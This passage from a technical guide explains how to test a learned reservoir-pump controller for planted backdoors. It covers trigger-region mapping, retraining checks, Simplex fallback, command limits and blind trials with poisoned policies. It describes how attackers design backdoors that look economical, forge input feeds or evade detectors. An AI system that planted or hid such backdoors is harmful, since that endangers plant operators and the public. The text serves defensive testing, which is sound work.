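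The length of the rollout should therefore depend on how much the plant can store. The reservoir holds 4 m of usable water, which lasts 8.9 hours at steady demand, so the effect of one command largely disappears within a day or so. Lademann and colleagues trained their controller on seven-day periods to include the difference between weekdays and weekends. In much longer rollouts, the demand and price forecasts become less reliable, and the suspect controller has more time to do something unrelated to the command being examined.

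A tester might also wrongly excuse a bad command by assuming that its benefit will come later. The tester can limit this risk by writing down when the saving should appear, such as by the end of the next peak, and leaving the group unexplained if it has not appeared by then. Kley-Holsteg warns that the end of a simulated run can distort the results, as the end of the forecast did for the reservoir's MPC. Crediting the water left in the tank helps reduce this distortion too.

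### Backdoors built to look economical

An attacker who knows about the triage can plant a backdoor that passes it. Suppose the attacker plans to cut the power to the pump on a certain evening and wants the tank to be low then. The backdoor only has to postpone more pumping than usual that day, which passes the triage because every such command saves money. State A shows how postponing pumping reduces the reserve. After three hours, the learned controller has saved 24.0 and the level is 2.19 m, which lasts 2.6 hours if the pump then fails. The PI controller would have left enough for 5.6 hours.

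A clean controller also accepts a lower tank level in exchange for savings every day, so the tester can't treat that trade as suspicious in itself. The tester can, however, set a firm reserve that the controller may not use for savings. Kley-Holsteg's schedules work roughly like this, because savings take priority only while the level is in its normal range, and the level gets increasing priority once it leaves that range. With a firm reserve, commands that pass the triage can't leave the tank lower than the operator has already accepted, as long as the model is right, but an attacker can still use up everything above the reserve.

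The neighbour check is also useful here, comparing days instead of levels. If the controller lets the tank fall to 2.2 m one evening but keeps it above 3 m on others with the same price, demand and forecast, the saving doesn't explain the difference. An attacker can evade this check by making the controller postpone pumping to the same degree every day, but that policy has no trigger, and the operator would see the low levels in the ordinary records.

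An attacker who can alter the controller's inputs could also make a divergence look explained. A forged price of 0.80 makes it reasonable to stop the pump, and a rollout that takes its price from the controller's own log will also favor stopping. The tester should take prices from a separate record. In the German market that Kley-Holsteg describes, the day-ahead auction publishes each day's prices around noon on the day before, so an operator who buys there can check the logged prices against the published ones.

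## Confirming a suspected trigger region and deciding what to do

Triage left state B unexplained. At 4.7 m, with demand at 0.02 m³ per second and power at its peak price, the learned controller runs the pump at 0.5 while the PI controller stops it. The tester now has to find out how far this behaviour extends, what causes it and what harm it could do.

### Mapping the region

The tester starts at B and changes one input at a time, keeping the others fixed. A coarse scan shows roughly where the command changes, and repeated halving then locates the edge. Ten halvings narrow a 1 m interval to a millimetre. For 27 inputs with two edges each, the halving takes 540 commands, or about a hundredth of a second. The coarse scan is necessary because halving finds a single edge and would miss a separate piece of the region further away.

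Suppose the results for B are as follows. The numbers are again fictitious.

| Input | Value at B | Range where the command stays near 0.5 | Command just outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 4.7 m | 4.60 m to a full tank | 0.02 |
| Demand | 0.02 m³ per second | 0.012 to 0.031 | 0.01 |
| Hour of the week | Tuesday, 18:00 | every hour from Monday to Friday | 0 |
| Price | 0.24 | every price tried | none found |

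These lines all pass through B, so they could miss a more complicated shape, such as a tilted band in level and demand. To check, the tester draws a few thousand random points inside the box that the table describes, and as many just outside it. If the command is between 0.48 and 0.52 at nearly all the inside points and below 0.05 at the outside points, the box is a good description and the price doesn't matter. If many inside points behave normally, the tester has to trace the edges again from other starting points.

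This map is suspicious because the command jumps by 0.48 within a one-centimetre change in level, and inside the region it hardly changes even when demand more than doubles. Many attacks train controllers to give this kind of flat response. In *UNIDOOR*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors that tie each trigger to one target command. They counted a success when the agent's command came within 0.05 of the target, which happened in 85 to 98 per cent of triggered states on three simulated robot tasks.

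A flat response is not a reliable sign of a backdoor, though. Ma and colleagues distinguish backdoors that produce a flat response from another kind, in which the trigger switches the agent to a different policy, so the command can vary as much inside the region as outside it. Clean networks also produce flat commands wherever they reach an actuator limit. A command stuck at 0 or 1 is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor, but one stuck at 0.5 is odd because no limit holds the pump there.

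### A second simulator and the real control hardware

A second simulator can show whether the original one made a bad command look good. It can't test the map, because the network gives the same command for the same inputs in any simulator. In *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?*, Zhao, Gammulle and Fernando (2026) trained controllers for small simulated cooling systems and found that the agents quickly exploited any physically impossible source of free cooling. If overfilling the reservoir at peak price pays off in the supplier's simulator but not in an independent one, someone has to read that part of the supplier's code.

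The tester can also put the supplier's simulator into state B and stop the pump. The level should fall by 0.18 m an hour. If it doesn't, the simulator isn't carrying out the command correctly. The attack by Rathbun and colleagues uses this kind of interference to penalize an agent for ignoring the trigger. A simulator that hasn't been tampered with can also fail this check. When Zhao and colleagues restored a saved state, their simulated plant did not respond correctly to later changes in its inputs, so they replayed each run from the start. A tester who starts rollouts from saved states should confirm a few of them by replaying from the start.

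In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the plant's actual control computer receives simulated sensor signals and drives a simulated pump. This tests the network as it will run in the plant, including its rounding, filters and timing. For example, if the installed software rounds the level to the nearest 5 cm, a trigger region 1 cm wide may grow or disappear.

### Retraining to find the cause

Comparing the suspect policy with clean policies trained in a trusted simulator is useful, but it is weak evidence by itself. The tester chose B because the suspect policy behaved oddly there, and each clean policy probably behaves oddly in some states of its own, as the agents of He and colleagues did, so the suspect policy could differ from the clean ones in B without having a backdoor.

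A stronger test is to train a second set of policies in the suspect simulator, with new random starting weights. Both sets should use the same reward function, so that only the simulator differs. A rule planted through the simulator should reappear in the same place, while accidental defects should move or disappear between training runs. Across the five training runs of Rathbun and colleagues, the attack's success rate had a standard deviation of at most about 2 percentage points on the three MuJoCo tasks and about 6 on the two tasks built for real robots.

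| Check | Backdoor | Extrapolation error | Reward-design fault | Fault in the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | anywhere | states that were rare in training | wherever the reward pays for the wrong thing | where the reference's limits, memory or model are wrong |
| Learned command inside | often close to one value | usually drifts with the inputs | follows the inputs that affect the reward | reacts normally |
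| Edges | often sharp | usually gradual, often open on one side | often at a threshold in the reward | often at a threshold in the reference |
| Inputs that matter | may include irrelevant ones | those outside their usual range | those that affect the reward | those the reference uses or wrongly ignores |
| New policies, suspect simulator | region returns if the simulator planted it | region moves or disappears | region returns | region returns |
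| New policies, trusted simulator | region disappears | region moves or disappears | region returns | region returns |
| Second, independent reference | also diverges | also diverges | also diverges | agrees with the learned controller |

An extrapolation error is a bad output in a state that was rare or absent in the network's training. A reward-design fault is a reward function that encourages behavior the operator doesn't want, for example because it has no penalty for overflow.

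The signs overlap a good deal. The region around B extends to a full tank, which is typical of an extrapolation error, but a sharp difference between Friday and Saturday at the same level, demand and price is hard to explain that way. If the region returns after retraining in the suspect simulator but not in the trusted one, the simulator is almost certainly the source. That doesn't show intent, because an honest mistake in the simulator's weekday data would give the same test results as a planted one. Only the code and its history can distinguish them. The region's disappearance after retraining doesn't clear the supplier either. If an attacker altered the finished weights or the supplier's training software, policies that the operator trains with other software won't have the region, and it will look like an accident.

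### Reachability and harm

The PI controller aims for 3.5 m, so the plant's old records may contain no visits to 4.6 m. The learned controller fills the tank at night, when power is cheap and demand is low, and could reach the region several times a week. The tester should therefore count visits in long simulated runs under the learned controller. At a command of 0.5, the tank fills from 4.6 m in about an hour and a half and then overflows.

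If a trigger region can be reached only with a forged input, the tester has to ask whether the backdoor lets the forger do anything new. Someone who can forge the level can already stop the PI controller's pump by reporting 4.8 m, so a backdoor triggered by the level adds little. A backdoor triggered by a certain price is much worse, because the price has no effect on the PI controller. If a forged price stops the pump when the level is 2.0 m, the tank can reach its minimum in a little over two hours, and the attacker needs only access to an outside data feed.

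The harm from an active backdoor depends on the plant. When Ma and colleagues kept a trigger on continuously, an agent that had balanced a pole for 495 steps dropped it after about 10, and the average score of a simulated lunar lander fell from 238 to −859, far below the score for random actions. Both tasks are fast and unstable, and neither has protective equipment. A reservoir operator has hours to react, but pressure in a pipe or voltage in a power network can leave the permitted range much sooner.

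The tester should compare that time with how long the protective systems take to respond. A float switch that cuts the pump at 4.9 m would prevent the overflow at B. An alarm that reads the same level sensor as the controller would not help against a forged reading, and neither device would react to a backdoor that wears out the pump by starting it too often. A region that the plant can't reach and nobody can imitate with forged readings does no direct harm, but if its signs point to a backdoor, it is still a good reason to distrust everything else from the same supplier.

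### Rejecting, retraining or restricting the controller

If the evidence points to a planted backdoor, the operator should stop using both the controller and its simulator. Handing control to the PI controller above 4.5 m would sacrifice very little, but it would exclude only the region that was found, and the policy may contain others. Ma and colleagues planted several backdoors in the same policy, with an average success rate of 68 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for single ones. Excluding the region is a reasonable remedy for an ordinary extrapolation error, provided the excluded box has a margin around it.

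Retraining should start from fresh weights in a trusted simulator, because continuing to train the poisoned network is risky. Ma and colleagues tried continuing with a method that repeatedly changes the size of the training steps, which other researchers had found effective against backdoors in other kinds of network. It quickly reduced the attack's success, but the agent's ordinary performance collapsed and did not recover. For the simulator, Rathbun and colleagues recommend open-source or in-house software whose code the user can inspect, though they admit that inspection can miss things.

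Meanwhile the plant can fall back to the reference controller, and the loss in performance may be smaller than the operator expects. In two of the cooling problems that Zhao and colleagues simulated, both without storage, the learned controller beat the best simple rule by 1.3 and 0.18 per cent of the baseline energy use. In a third problem, with a chilled-water tank, the learned controller cut the weekly cost by 7.8 per cent and a tuned rule cut it by 6.3 per cent, but the controller from a second training run cut it by only 4.0 per cent. In the fourth, cooling a building before the peak, a hand-tuned rule saved 12.0 per cent and the learned controller saved 5.6 per cent. Each result comes from one short test period, so the ranking of controllers with similar results is uncertain.

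Other comparisons report much larger gains. Musgrave and Bhattacharjee (2025), in *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management*, claim savings of up to 28 per cent for chillers that serve nine university buildings, but against a rule that only reacts to present conditions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live trials in two commercial cooling plants, with savings of 9 and 13 per cent over the existing rule-based controller. The savings lost by falling back on a rule therefore depend heavily on how good the rule is, and an operator should tune it before concluding that the plant can't do without the learned controller. In the live trials, the learned controller only set targets for trusted controllers and did not drive the equipment directly, which also limits what a backdoor can do.

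### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture lets the learned controller run only while a trusted one could still return the plant to safety. Lui Sha described it in 2001, and according to *GURU* (2026), engineers have since applied it to flight control and spacecraft. It combines an unverified high-performance controller, a simpler verified controller, and a decision module that switches between them. A second copy of the learned controller would not work as the fallback, because it would have the same backdoor.

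At each step, the decision module predicts the state the learned controller's command would lead to. If the verified controller could keep the plant within its limits from that state, the module allows the command. Otherwise, the verified controller takes over until the plant is well inside the safe range again.

Suppose the reservoir must survive four hours of demand at 0.12 m³ per second, and the decision module acts every 15 minutes. Even at full pumping, the level falls by 0.18 m an hour, so the PI controller needs at least 1.72 m when the surge begins. A stopped pump can lower the level by another 0.27 m before the next decision. The module must therefore refuse a stop command whenever the level is below

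$$1 + 4 \times 0.18 + 0.27 = 1.99 \text{ m}$$

This means about a quarter of the tank's usable depth can't be used for savings. At the upper end, a command of 0.5 with no demand can raise the level by 0.11 m in 15 minutes, so the module takes over at 4.89 m. In state B, the module prevents the overflow, but the backdoor can still cause about 40 minutes of power use at peak prices before the module takes over. If the module returned control at 4.8 m, the backdoor would start again at once, so the return level should be below 4.6 m.

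In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) measured how cautious such a module needs to be. Their wheeled robot had to stay within 1 m of a path while they injected faults into its main controller. In a simulation that used the same equations as the safety proof, looking one step ahead was enough in all 4,000 runs. The verified controllers took over at an average of 0.39 to 0.44 m from the path, so they usually replaced the main controller before the robot had strayed half the permitted distance.

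In a more detailed simulation with wheel slip, the same one-step rule let the robot stray by as much as 3.3 m. Looking ten steps ahead fixed this in simulation, but the real robot still broke the limit in three interventions. With 15 steps, it stayed within 0.69 m. The decisions took an average of 0.03 milliseconds of each 50-millisecond cycle, so the rule's drawback is almost entirely that it restricts the main controller. In a plant, too, a switching level calculated from a simple model needs an extra margin and a test on the real equipment.

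Jäger and colleagues also considered filters that change an unsafe command as little as possible. Near a limit, these can switch on and off rapidly and wear out the actuator.

### Limiting the departure from the reference

Simplex does nothing while the plant is inside its safe range, so it can't stop waste or wear there. A limit on departure works in every state. With λ as the largest permitted difference, the pump receives

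$$u = u^R + \max\big(-\lambda,\ \min(\lambda,\ u^L - u^R)\big)$$

again limited to the range 0 to 1. An operator can put this limit around a finished policy, or have a policy trained with it from the start. A residual policy is a network that learns only the correction to a classical command. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inverter-based Volt-Var Control*, used one for voltage control in power networks, where an optimisation with an approximate grid model supplies the main command and the correction can't exceed a set fraction of the actuator's range. They note that this fraction can be too small or too large.

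In *Residual RL-MPC for Robust Microrobotic Cell Pushing Under Time-Varying Flow*, Yang and Das (2026) simulated a microrobot that pushes a cell along a curve against a changing current. A learned network could correct the commands of an MPC by at most 5, 15 or 30 per cent of the top speed. On average, the robot completed 30 per cent of the course with the tightest limit, 100 per cent with the middle one and 92 per cent with the loosest. A tight limit can therefore remove most of the benefit of learning, though the best value will differ from plant to plant.

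For the reservoir, different limits have these effects at peak price:

| Limit λ | Command at A | Saving at A per hour | Command at B | Change of level at B per hour | Loss at B per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | −0.18 m | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.1 | −0.09 m | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 4.8 | 0.3 | +0.09 m | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 8.0 | 0.5 | +0.27 m | 8.0 |

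With a limit of 0.2, the pump at B delivers exactly what customers draw, so the level stays at 4.7 m and the tank doesn't overflow. The limit also reduces the saving at A from 8.0 to 3.2, because the controller can postpone only 20 kWh an hour instead of 50.

An asymmetric limit is better here. If the learned controller may go 0.5 below the PI command at peak price but only 0.05 above it, state A keeps its full saving and the level at B falls. Off-peak, the controller needs more room above the PI command to refill the tank. The limit then depends on the price, which the operator should take from a source other than the controller's own feed. Otherwise, a forged price could loosen the limit.

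The limit must also apply to the difference from the reference command, not from the pump's previous command. Otherwise a backdoor could lower the command by 0.2 at every step and stop the pump within five steps. If the learned controller holds the level at 3.0 m for three hours by design, windup in a PI reference raises the lowest permitted command from 0.5 to 0.65, and much of the saving is lost. Using the steady-state value of *I* avoids this.

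A limit of 0.2 still allows harm that builds up slowly. Suppose a backdoor adds 0.2 to the PI command during five peak hours every day, starting from a water level of 3.5 m. The PI command falls as the tank fills, so the level never rises by more than 0.5 m and no alarm sounds. But the pump still uses about 46 kWh a day at the peak price instead of the off-peak price, which costs about 2,700 a year, or up to 8 per cent of the power bill. A backdoor can also make the pump speed up and slow down all day within the limit, and can switch it on and off when the PI command is below 0.2.

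The limit gives no protection when the reference itself is wrong. If someone forges the level reading, the reference command and the permitted range both move with it. If the PI controller suffers from windup, as the classical controller did in the underwater-vehicle test by Agyei and colleagues, the limit prevents a sound learned controller from correcting the mistake.

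## Checking that the test can find a planted backdoor

Runtime restrictions matter most for backdoors that the test has missed, so the operator needs to know how often the test misses them. If the tester chooses the reference, states, cut-off or acceptable reasons poorly, the test could miss a backdoor without anyone noticing.

Software engineers use mutation testing to check their test suites. They put small deliberate errors into a working program, such as "less than" in place of "less than or equal", and run the test suite on each altered copy. An error that no test catches points to a gap in the suite. The equivalent here is to train policies with known backdoors, mix them with clean ones and run the whole test on all of them.

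### A blind trial

One team trains the policies, and a second team tests them without knowing which ones have a backdoor, or how many. For the reservoir, the first team could vary three properties:

| Property | Values |
|---|---|
| Width of the trigger, as a share of each input's range | 1%, 5%, 20% |
| Number of inputs in the trigger | 1, 2, 4 |
| Harmful change in the pump command | 0.05, 0.2, complete stop |

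These make 27 combinations. The first team trains each one with three training seeds (sets of random starting weights), which gives 81 poisoned policies. With 40 clean policies, the total is 121. Chin and colleagues needed 9.2 minutes to train a PPO network, and at that rate training all 121 takes about 18.5 hours.

The clean and poisoned policies should be trained with the same software for the same number of steps. Otherwise the second team may detect a difference in training instead of the backdoor. The second team should also set its thresholds using clean policies other than the 40 in the trial.

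The second team tests every policy with the same budget, for example comparing it with the PI controller in 100,000 states and with the MPC in 1,000, then running one hour of exact search. If the team kept searching each policy until it found something, the trial would provide little evidence of how well a real test that stops after a day would work.

### Counting finds, false alarms and hours

The second team should be credited with finding a backdoor only if it names a state inside the planted trigger region. At the rates assumed for the triage, even a clean policy leaves about 20 unexplained groups, so without this rule a team could call every policy suspicious and score 81 out of 81.

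Suppose the results are as follows. Each cell covers nine policies, with three trigger widths and three seeds.

| Harmful change | 1 input | 2 inputs | 4 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete stop | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| 0.2 | 7 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| 0.05 | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

The overall rate is 39 of 81, or 48 per cent, but it depends on which backdoors the first team planted. The rate would have been 100 per cent if the team had planted only complete stops on one or two inputs, and 4 per cent if it had planted only the smallest changes. The second team should therefore report the whole table.

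The team can also use the table to improve the test. A hundred thousand random states have slightly less than an even chance of entering a four-input trigger with 5 per cent windows, and almost no chance if the windows are 1 per cent. The team therefore needs a guided or exact search to find the backdoors missed at the top right. In the bottom row, the samples enter the triggers with one or two inputs, but a change of 0.05 is too small to distinguish from the innocent differences. More samples would not help there, but longer rollouts might.

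With only three seeds per combination, even if the team detects all three policies of one type, the true detection rate for that type could still be as low as 37 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If the team rejects none of the 40 clean policies, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 7 per cent, at the same confidence level. The team should also report the number of unexplained groups per clean policy, because it determines the engineers' workload.

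If an engineer spends half an hour on each unexplained group, a policy with 20 groups takes ten hours. The whole trial takes 1,210 hours, or 31 for each of the 39 finds. Each find would take much longer in a real purchase, because backdoors would be rarer than in the trial, where two thirds of the policies have one. If only one controller in 100 has a backdoor and the test finds 48 per cent of them, each find takes about 2,100 hours. To save work in the trial, the team can run the automatic stages on every policy and do the manual triage on only a random sample.

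### Published evidence from other methods

Nobody seems to have published such a trial comparing learned plant controllers with a PID controller, an MPC or operator rules, although a limited literature search could have missed one. The nearest evidence comes from methods for detecting backdoors in simulated robots, video games and mobile networks without using a classical controller.

*Plan2Cleanse* treats the search for a trigger as a planning problem. In its robot and network experiments, the trigger is a sequence of actions by another agent, such as an opposing robot or a phone on the network. The search builds a tree of possible sequences and simulates the policy's reaction to each. It mostly explores the branches where the policy's reward has fallen furthest. It doesn't need the policy's weights or clean training data.

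The experiments used ten poisoned policies for each robot or network environment and ran the search from 500 random seeds, with up to 1,000 simulated runs per seed. The table gives the share of seeds from which each method found at least one trigger. The middle column shows results for an older method, which trains a second network to provoke the failure.

| Task | Random search | Trained second network | Tree search |
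|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot (Ant) | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Humanoid robot | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Mobile network, trigger nearly always works | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Mobile network, trigger sometimes works | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Mobile network, trigger rarely works | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

The first row shows why a trial should include random search with the same budget. The detection rate was 59.5 per cent, but random actions reached 58.6 per cent. The budget also matters. The older method's developers reported about 80 per cent on the humanoid with 3,000 runs, compared with 60.9 per cent here with 1,000.

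The rule for accepting a sequence as a trigger differed between tasks. For the four-legged robot, the loss of reward had to be an outlier by more than four robust standard deviations among 500 random sequences. For the humanoid, the robot had to fall over, and for the network, another user had to lose its connection. A sequence could therefore be accepted even if it was not the planted one, but the accepted sequences resembled the planted ones. On the humanoid, their average distance from the planted trigger was 2.5, compared with 3.7 for sequences from a clean policy.

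The evidence on false alarms is weaker. The search found no valid triggers in clean policies, but *Plan2Cleanse* doesn't say how many clean policies were tested. If there was one for each of the five environments, including the two Atari games, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 45 per cent. Another test with noisy rewards produced no false alarms in 100,000 runs, but repeated runs of a few policies don't show how often false alarms would occur across many policies. The 500 seeds have the same weakness, since they repeat the search on a small set of backdoors.

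*BehaviorGuard* watches the policy while it runs. For a policy that chooses from a fixed list of actions, it compares the probability *p* of each action *k* at time *t* with the mean μ and standard deviation σ from clean runs:

$$\text{drift}_t = \frac12 \sum_k \left(\frac{p_{t,k}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2$$

Suppose a policy can only switch a pump on or off, and in clean runs the probability of "on" averages 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1. If that probability rises to 0.9, the probabilities of both actions are three standard deviations from their clean-run averages, so the drift is 3² = 9. The method combines the average drift over a run with the share of unusual values, and flags the run if the result exceeds the 95th percentile of clean runs. It therefore also flags about one clean run in 20.

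On four Atari games, the area under the curve (AUC) was above 0.90. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned case scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. According to *BehaviorGuard*, poisoned policies drift even when no trigger is present, because learning the hidden rule slightly changes their ordinary behaviour. If so, a plant operator could find a backdoor without ever entering its trigger region. But the drift values of poisoned policies were more scattered than those of clean ones in the single-player games and more concentrated in the two-player robot tasks. Nobody knows which pattern, if either, to expect in a pump station.

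*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) scores each step separately. Guo and Huang fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates its own uncertainty, to 20,000 runs recorded in an environment without triggers. The alarm score is the model's uncertainty, which is high for a state and action unlike anything in the recordings. The average AUC was 0.856 on three Atari games with a patch of pixels as the trigger, and 0.859 on four two-player robot tasks. Guo and Huang evaluated only policies that they had not used to fit the model.

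The detector caught 75 and 80 per cent of the triggered steps in two of the games under a newer attack, and wrongly flagged about 10 per cent of the ordinary steps. The reservoir controller makes a decision every 15 minutes, so the same error rate would produce about ten false alarms a day. If a backdoor stopped the pump for two hours once a month, the detector would flag six of the eight triggered decisions, but it would also raise nearly 300 false alarms that month.

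### How far these results apply to a plant

All three methods need something that a plant owner may not have. The tree search in *Plan2Cleanse* needs a definition of harm and a simulator that accepts the attacker's inputs. If the only simulator came from the supplier under suspicion, it may hide the harm. *BehaviorGuard* needs clean runs. Its basic formula also needs action probabilities, but many pump controllers output a single number. An extension covers the continuous commands in the two-player robot tasks. The baseline may also need recalibration when conditions change, which in a plant could happen with every season or new setpoint.

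The recordings for *PolicyGuard* contain up to 200 steps each, for a total of up to four million. At one decision every 15 minutes, collecting four million steps from a reservoir would take 114 years, so the recordings would have to come from a trusted simulator. They must also be free of triggered behaviour, for the same reason that the calibration data for a threshold must be. A PI command, by contrast, requires no recordings of the policy.

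Damage also shows up more slowly in the reservoir than in a humanoid robot, which falls within seconds of a bad command and so gives a search guided by lost reward a clear signal. If a backdoor stops the reservoir's pump for two hours at 3.5 m, the level falls by 0.9 m, no limit is broken and the bill may go down. *Plan2Cleanse* had a milder version of this difficulty in the mobile network, where triggers were harder to find for phones with a strong connection because it masked the damage. A tester who searches for harm in a reservoir should therefore start from low levels, where little stored water can mask it. Comparing commands reveals the stop immediately at any level, but it also reveals all the stops that a backdoor didn't cause.

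The length of the triggers matters too. The tree search looked 10 steps ahead for the humanoid and the network, and 60 for the four-legged robot. In the reservoir, 10 steps cover two and a half hours, so a trigger that takes a day to complete would need a search 96 steps ahead.

Some differences make backdoors easier to find in a plant controller. A reservoir controller may have four inputs instead of a screen full of pixels, the water level follows a simple equation, and the tester can leave the computer running for days. Nobody has measured whether these advantages outweigh the slower signal, so the published detection rates can't replace a trial on the operator's own type of plant.

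### Material for the trial

The first team can take ideas from published backdoors for continuous commands. Ma and colleagues, whose backdoors tie each trigger to one target command, tested 53 designs on 11 tasks with three seeds. When they planted a single backdoor, its average success ranged from 62.3 to 98.5 per cent depending on the task and training algorithm. Two older methods they tried for comparison never succeeded on one of the robot tasks. Before the trial, the first team should therefore check what command each poisoned policy gives in its trigger region. If the pump runs as usual, there is no backdoor to find, and counting that policy as a miss would make the test look worse than it is.

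In *PNAct*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors that break a safety limit without reducing the reward. Their simulated robots had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. Each contact with a hazard added to a cost, and the limit was an average cost of 25 per run. In one version of the task with a car, the trigger raised the average cost from 16.3 to 41.9, while the reward rose from 18.0 to 24.7. In 40 of the 45 combinations of task and training settings, the policy exceeded the limit with the trigger and respected it without, and the trigger did not lower the reward.

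For the reservoir, the equivalent backdoor delays pumping until the tank is below its reserve, which also lowers the bill. By default, *Plan2Cleanse* searches for triggers that reduce reward, so it would move away from this one, although its user can make it search for a broken limit instead. The trial should include such backdoors to check that the second team doesn't dismiss them because of its cost comparison.

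How the first team inserts the backdoor also affects the result. Guo and Huang compared backdoors that a policy had learned in training with hard-coded ones, where an if-then rule hands control to a second, malicious policy. Four other detection methods had average AUCs between 0.71 and 0.90 on the learned backdoors and about 0.5 on the hard-coded ones, while *PolicyGuard* stayed near 0.87. A trial with only learned backdoors would have greatly overstated how well those four methods work. For the reservoir, a hard-coded rule is a hard test of gradient ascent because its edges are perfectly sharp, but a learned backdoor is closer to what a malicious simulator would produce.

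The first team should also design a few backdoors to evade this test, and report them separately. Guo and Huang tried this on two of the two-player tasks by choosing malicious actions that their detector rated as normal. The backdoor worked only when they poisoned more than 40 per cent of the training. Above that level, the attack worked better, but the policy's ordinary performance dropped and the detector's scores rose. These results are encouraging but cover only one way of evading one detector. No trial of this kind can give assurance about the signature-based backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, because no efficient search can find their triggers.

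The poisoned policies are a hazard, so the first team should keep them off the plant's computers and delete them after the trial.

### What a test report should state

Someone who was not involved should be able to judge the result from the written report. For the reservoir, the entries might look like this, again with fictitious numbers:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Policy tested | checksum of the installed weights and version of the control software |
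| References and their origin | PI with the plant's own gains; MPC built from drawings and the pump's data sheet; no data from the supplier's simulator |
| State ranges | level 1 to 5 m, demand 0 to 0.12 m³ per second, price 0 to 0.50, every hour of the week; no forged readings outside these ranges |
| Sample counts | 35,040 logged states, 100,000 random states, 1,000 states compared with the MPC |
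| Threshold | highest score among 19 clean policies, fixed before the test |
| Flagged groups | 400, of which the rollouts explained 380 |
| Cases left open | 2 of the remaining 20, each with a map of the region and the worst harm in simulation |
| Blind trial | finds by type of trigger, rejected clean policies, hours per find |
| Smallest trigger probably found | complete stop, two inputs, windows of 1% |

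The report includes the network's checksum because a clean result applies only to the network that the team tested. If the supplier retrains the controller, the operator needs a new test. The open cases are easy to leave out, but the report needs them because the operator has to decide whether to restrict the controller in those states.

The team needs both the sample count and the blind trial to fill in the last row. The hit-probability formula gives 100,000 random states a 95 per cent chance of entering a two-input trigger at least once if each window covers about 0.55 per cent of its input's range, or 2 cm of water level. For a four-input trigger, the same chance requires windows of about 7.4 per cent, or 30 cm.

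A test that enters the trigger region finds the backdoor only if the second team also notices the divergence and classes it as unexplained. In the trial, the narrowest two-input triggers had windows of 1 per cent, and the team found all three complete stops of that type. Three finds are too few to say that the test would "probably" find others, so the first team could plant ten more. If the second team finds all ten, the detection rate for this type is at least 79 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The report can then say that the test would probably have found a backdoor of this type, and should add that it would probably have missed a change of 0.05 in the pump command.
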